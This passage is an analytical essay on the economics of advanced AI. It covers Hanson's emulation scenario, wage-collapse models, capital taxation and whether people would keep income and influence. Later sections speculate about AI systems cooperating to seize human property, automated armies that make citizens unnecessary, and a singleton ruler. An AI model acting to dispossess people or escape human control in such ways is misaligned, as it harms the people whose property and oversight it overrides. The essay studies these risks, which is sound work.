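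Hanson has reason to be cautious about claims that human-level AI is near. In 1983 he left graduate school for AI research because new demonstrations made it seem close, and he says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He prefers to track AI's share of world income, which has long been very small. That is a sensible way to judge when people will lose their jobs, but AI's income lags behind its abilities. The measure also gives little support to the view that emulations will come first. For that to happen, designed AI would have to stall for several decades while brain science solved problems that it has not yet solved for a worm. This is possible, but a 50% chance that emulations come first now looks much too high.

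Whichever technology comes first could soon bring the other. Hanson reasoned that if ems arrived halfway through three centuries of AI research, the remaining work would normally take about ten doublings of the economy. With output doubling every month, ems could finish it in ten months. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that if superintelligent AI came first, it would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce the first human emulation. The AI could speed up the analysis, but neurons would still need months to grow in the laboratory, and the scanning method would need tests on mice. The scan destroys the brain, so nobody could repeat it after a mistake.

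### What carries over to designed AI

In his 2012 talk, Hanson separated the results that need a copied brain from those that need only a machine worker that can be made in factories and copied as software. Rapid growth, falling wages and the possibility of living on investments need only the copyable machine worker, as does training one worker and then copying it. Companies can make better use of this copying with designed AI than with ems, because they do not have to persuade a model to be copied or to accept that a copy will end after one task.

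A company can often get an answer sooner from other kinds of AI too, by using more or faster chips or by dividing the work among many copies. But there is no reason to expect every design's cost to rise in strict proportion to its speed, which is what Hanson assumes for ems.

His argument that machines would take over most jobs at once is much harder to transfer. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that a new technology replaces an old one quickly if its average advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies between tasks. Suppose a machine does a typical task for a tenth of what a person charges. If its advantage varies by a factor of three in either direction, the machine is cheaper at everything. If it varies by a factor of 100, people are still ten times cheaper at the tasks that suit the machine least.

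An em's advantage over human workers should be fairly even across tasks, while designed AI has been much better at some tasks than at others. In Hanson's growth model, a more uneven advantage slows the takeover of jobs, and he expects designed AI to displace people more gradually than ems would. Designed AI could still displace people quickly if it improved fast enough to become cheaper than they are even at its worst tasks. An em would not depend on such rapid progress for its range of abilities, because it would get them from the brain it copies.

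Designed AI may not share human motives either. Hanson predicts how ems would behave from what we know about people. Designed AI may imitate human habits because it learns from human writing, but its training could also give it goals that no person has. We therefore can't infer much about designed AI from his forecasts about clans, friendships and retirement. His hope that ems would respect human property applies better to designed AI because it depends mostly on shared laws and banks, though it also depends partly on ems remembering having been human.

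Hanson thinks his picture could survive even if ems arrive late. In the same post he raised his estimate of the chance that the book will be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%, arguing that ems might take back many mental tasks from other software and that even a 10% share of world income would make the scenario relevant. He thinks brains combine their knowledge unusually well, while ordinary software consists of separate modules that become outdated sooner. That describes hand-written programs better than large neural networks, which also learn to combine many skills in one system. Ems would also have to be cheaper than such systems, so the first to find work might be copies of particular people whose memories or judgement somebody especially wanted.

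## Would people keep a share of the income?

Fast growth would make people better off only if some of the new income reached them. Most people live mainly on wages, which machine workers could drive down. If that happened, people would have to live on income from property or on government payments, and both depend on laws that somebody has to enforce.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do become more valuable as machines multiply.

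Suppose an economy has ten machines for every worker, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. While machines can do fewer than ten elevenths of all tasks, workers concentrate on the rest and earn more than a machine does. Beyond that point, too few tasks remain to keep every worker busy, so some have to compete with machines, which pulls the wage down to what a machine earns. With 100 machines per worker, the wage would not fall to that level until machines could do 99% of tasks. Investment in new machines can therefore protect wages, but only if it keeps up with automation.

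If some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. The table shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formulas for the values they use in their simulations.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | none, after a fall to what a machine earns |

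Jones and Tonetti estimated the rate of automation in the United States at about 1.7% a year, so by this calculation automation could become five times as fast and still raise wage growth. But the calculation is based on a dollar of capital in a fully automated economy producing 50 cents of output a year. If it produced less, investment would fall behind automation sooner.

Human work may also have a maximum complexity, since brains have limited computing power. Machines would then eventually be able to do every task, and wages would collapse however much people saved. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five. In the slower case, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are over. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. In both cases, output ends up growing by 18% a year, but the wage falls to about 64% below its starting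 value. In another simulation, machines take over many tasks in a short burst and then progress slowly. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If these resources account for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even when machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Automating research could help wages climb again after a collapse, because better technology raises what workers and machines produce. In the 20-year case, a government could also keep wages rising by slowing automation from about year 14, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had.

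### The computing cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what a person's work would be worth if machines could do every job but computing power was scarce. He calls work a "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without more of it, as with energy, food and research. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. He finds that machines would eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but people might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

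Wages would stay above zero because a chip used for one job can't be used for another at the same time. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes ten chip-hours. The nurse can then earn up to $20 an hour, but a hospital would rent the chips if she asked for $25. The same limit applies to supplementary work, which people keep only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

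Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed humans' share of total computing power, if we count each worker as the computing needed to replace them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second. Yudkowsky's estimate for all human brains combined was 10^26. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, and AI capacity doubled every ten months, the ceiling on labour's share would fall to a half after about 11 years and to 1% less than six years later. It would fall sooner if machines could do a person's job with less computing than a brain uses.

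Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before such machines existed. Some of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least that much. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing power and no input except human skill. Workers today already use machines, buildings and land, and anyone who withdrew would need to take some along. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly what people would earn with no machines at all. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, so it is much less reassuring than it first seems.

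Wages could still grow if machines also did research. In Restrepo's version of Jones's equation, if computing power grew by 20% a year and β was 3, technology and wages would grow by about 7% a year and output by about 27%. Workers would become much richer, but their share of income would shrink towards zero.

How suddenly people lost their income would depend on what was holding automation back. If firms knew how to automate a job but computing was scarce, they would replace workers gradually, and many could move to other tasks. If computing was plentiful and firms were waiting for better algorithms, a single breakthrough could eliminate a job almost at once. Workers whose jobs survived could earn a large premium for a while, then lose it just as suddenly.

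### Work that might stay human

Bara replies to Restrepo that people may keep doing physical work much longer than mental work. The reply is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, often need far more computing than mathematics does. In Bara's model, people keep a fixed share of all income if the economy needs some physical task that no amount of computing can automate. If the task is only very expensive to automate, labour's share still falls to zero in the end.

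In Bara's example, machines take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because he treats 10^22 operations as the world's computing capacity per year, but elsewhere gives the same number as its capacity per second. He also assumes only about 500,000 workers. With the per-second capacity and five billion workers, there would be enough computing capacity to automate physical work after about 50 years at his growth rate for computing, or after 12 or 13 years if capacity doubled every ten months, though somebody would still have to build the robots. Physical work could easily outlast office work, but this gives little reason to expect it to support wages forever.

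People may also keep jobs because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. If the economy grew 100-fold and people spent 10% of their income on human services, total wages would be about 17 times what they are now, assuming workers currently get 60% of income.

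Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if the alternatives were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from an excellent AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh note that human judges might become hard to defend if machines proved fairer. The preference seems most likely to last where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in sport or live music. But it supports wages only if people still have money to spend, because machines that owned most of the wealth might not spend it on human singers.

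### Living on capital

Hanson and Bostrom both point out that people who own assets could grow rich even as wages vanish. In Hanson's growth model, the economy doubles every 18 months. Someone who invests $10,000 at that rate and reinvests all the returns has $640,000 after nine years, while someone with no assets gains nothing. An owner who spends half the returns ends up with about $80,000, but their share of the world's wealth falls to an eighth of what it was.

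Many people have nothing to invest. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that about 42% owned no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. Inequality is often measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, income inequality would rise at least to the level of wealth inequality.

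Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising after that. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that fortunes tend to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because each additional machine made workers scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Machines that replaced workers completely would end this effect. The biggest savers would then own a growing share of wealth, and nobody could catch up by working.

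The richest investors may also have access to better investments. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now, and most small savers cannot buy shares in them. Poor countries would have a similar problem, since they have often caught up by combining foreign machines with cheap labour. If labour were no longer worth much, a country's income would depend mostly on the capital it already had.

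### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. The capital tax has to be worldwide because investors can move their money. If one country raises its tax and all new investment goes to another, the other country will have twice as much capital in about a decade if returns are 5% a year, and in a year at most if they are 100%.

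The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. For it to do so, unless machines could replace people perfectly in everything, new machines would have to keep earning enough to attract investment, however many already existed. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want another 3% for waiting, each additional machine would have to return at least 33% a year forever. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push returns below that.

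He is right that zero is an extreme case, but a tiny share would be almost as bad for anyone who lived on wages. Growth eventually stops in Korinek and Suh's version with scarce natural resources. If resources earn 10% of income and the other starting values stay the same, their formulas imply that growth stops at roughly 100,000 machines per worker. Labour would then get less than 0.001% of all income.

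Albrecht's stronger objection is that workers could end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, savers will invest only where they can earn 10% before tax. Firms then have fewer machines, and as long as machines make workers more productive, wages fall. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it.

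This is a good reason not to introduce such a tax while most people still live on wages. It is much weaker once wages are negligible, since workers then have little pay to lose. Even during the transition, the government could pay the revenue to workers, which might more than make up for their lower wages. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would then depend on saving. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on spending, paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this slowdown in a simple model but would not stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated.

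The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, replies that inequality is not the main problem if everyone has plenty. A very small tax could support everybody in such a rich economy. If output were 100 times as large as now, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. But he worries that great wealth turns into political power, and he thinks Trammell and Patel assume far too much about who could collect taxes at all.

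### Would machines respect human property?

Hanson hopes that shared laws and banks would protect human property, while Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority of owners could keep theirs indefinitely. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky more dismissively compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Hanson's argument depends on machines being unable to take people's property without endangering their own. History gives reason to doubt this. When Henry VIII seized the lands of England's monasteries in the 1530s, other landowners kept their titles, and many bought the seized land. Powerful machines could similarly agree to take property only from humans, and that rule would be just as easy to distinguish from a general attack on property.

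One proposal would let AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. Zvi objects that the AIs that invested best would end up with nearly all the capital, even if they respected every human claim. If people were not losing their wealth fast enough, the AIs might also cooperate to take the rest. But he thinks it will be hard for AIs to do business if they cannot own anything.

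Hanson's hope seems most reasonable while people still own a large part of the economy and machines need human courts, banks and customers. It becomes less reasonable as machines build their own institutions. A machine that valued keeping its agreements for its own sake might keep respecting human property, but markets do not guarantee that machines will have this value.

### Influence after people stop being needed

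People could lose control even if nobody seized their property. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would gradually lose influence once states and firms no longer needed them. Governments now rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and companies rely on them as workers and customers. A government with automated industry and a robot army could ignore a general strike, and it would have no human soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

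Trammell and Patel discuss a historical version of this argument, which holds that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise, so their political power might disappear along with their jobs. They reply that power can also come from being able to cause destruction, and that ordinary people might keep enough of this power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit, because societies would have to deliberately maintain what work used to provide.

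Kulveit answers that the human share of the capacity for violence would also go to zero. If machines also provided the police and the defences against new weapons, he seems right that human threats would have little effect. Even if he is wrong, a society that depended on its citizens' ability to threaten disaster would be dangerous to live in.

Trammell and Patel's better argument is that redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial test of Kulveit's worry, because their governments need less from taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has stayed one and invests its oil income in a public fund. Arrangements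 made while governments still need their citizens may therefore have the best chance of lasting.

Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, whose returns everyone shares. The universal income would depend on each new government continuing to pay it. Shares in computing power would grow with the economy and might be harder to take back, although a government that controlled the courts could still cancel them.

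### The human share in each picture

| Picture | Human wages | Human property | What people's share depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Close to the cost of running an em | Nearly everything at first, then less if ems save more | Courts and banks that serve both ems and people |
| Multipolar | At most the cost of replacing a person | A shrinking share unless people reinvest as much as their rivals | Property law that the strongest powers accept, and taxes that capital cannot escape |
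| Singleton | Whatever the ruler allows | Anything from everything to nothing | The ruler's goals, and any limits set before it gains control |

People start in a stronger position in the emulation scenario than in the other two, because they own the hardware and the emulated workers share their human motives. They would have to defend that position for longer if the emulation economy grew more slowly than Hanson expects.

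In a multipolar world, people would need governments to cooperate on taxes while competing in almost everything else. A state that taxed its machines heavily to support its citizens could lose investment to one that did not, and might eventually be too weak to protect its people. A minimum tax agreed between the leading powers would help, but only if the states that joined could punish those that stayed out.

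A singleton would have no such difficulty, since capital would have nowhere else to go. It could give everyone a generous income with very little effect on its other plans. But people would have no rival power to turn to if it stopped paying.
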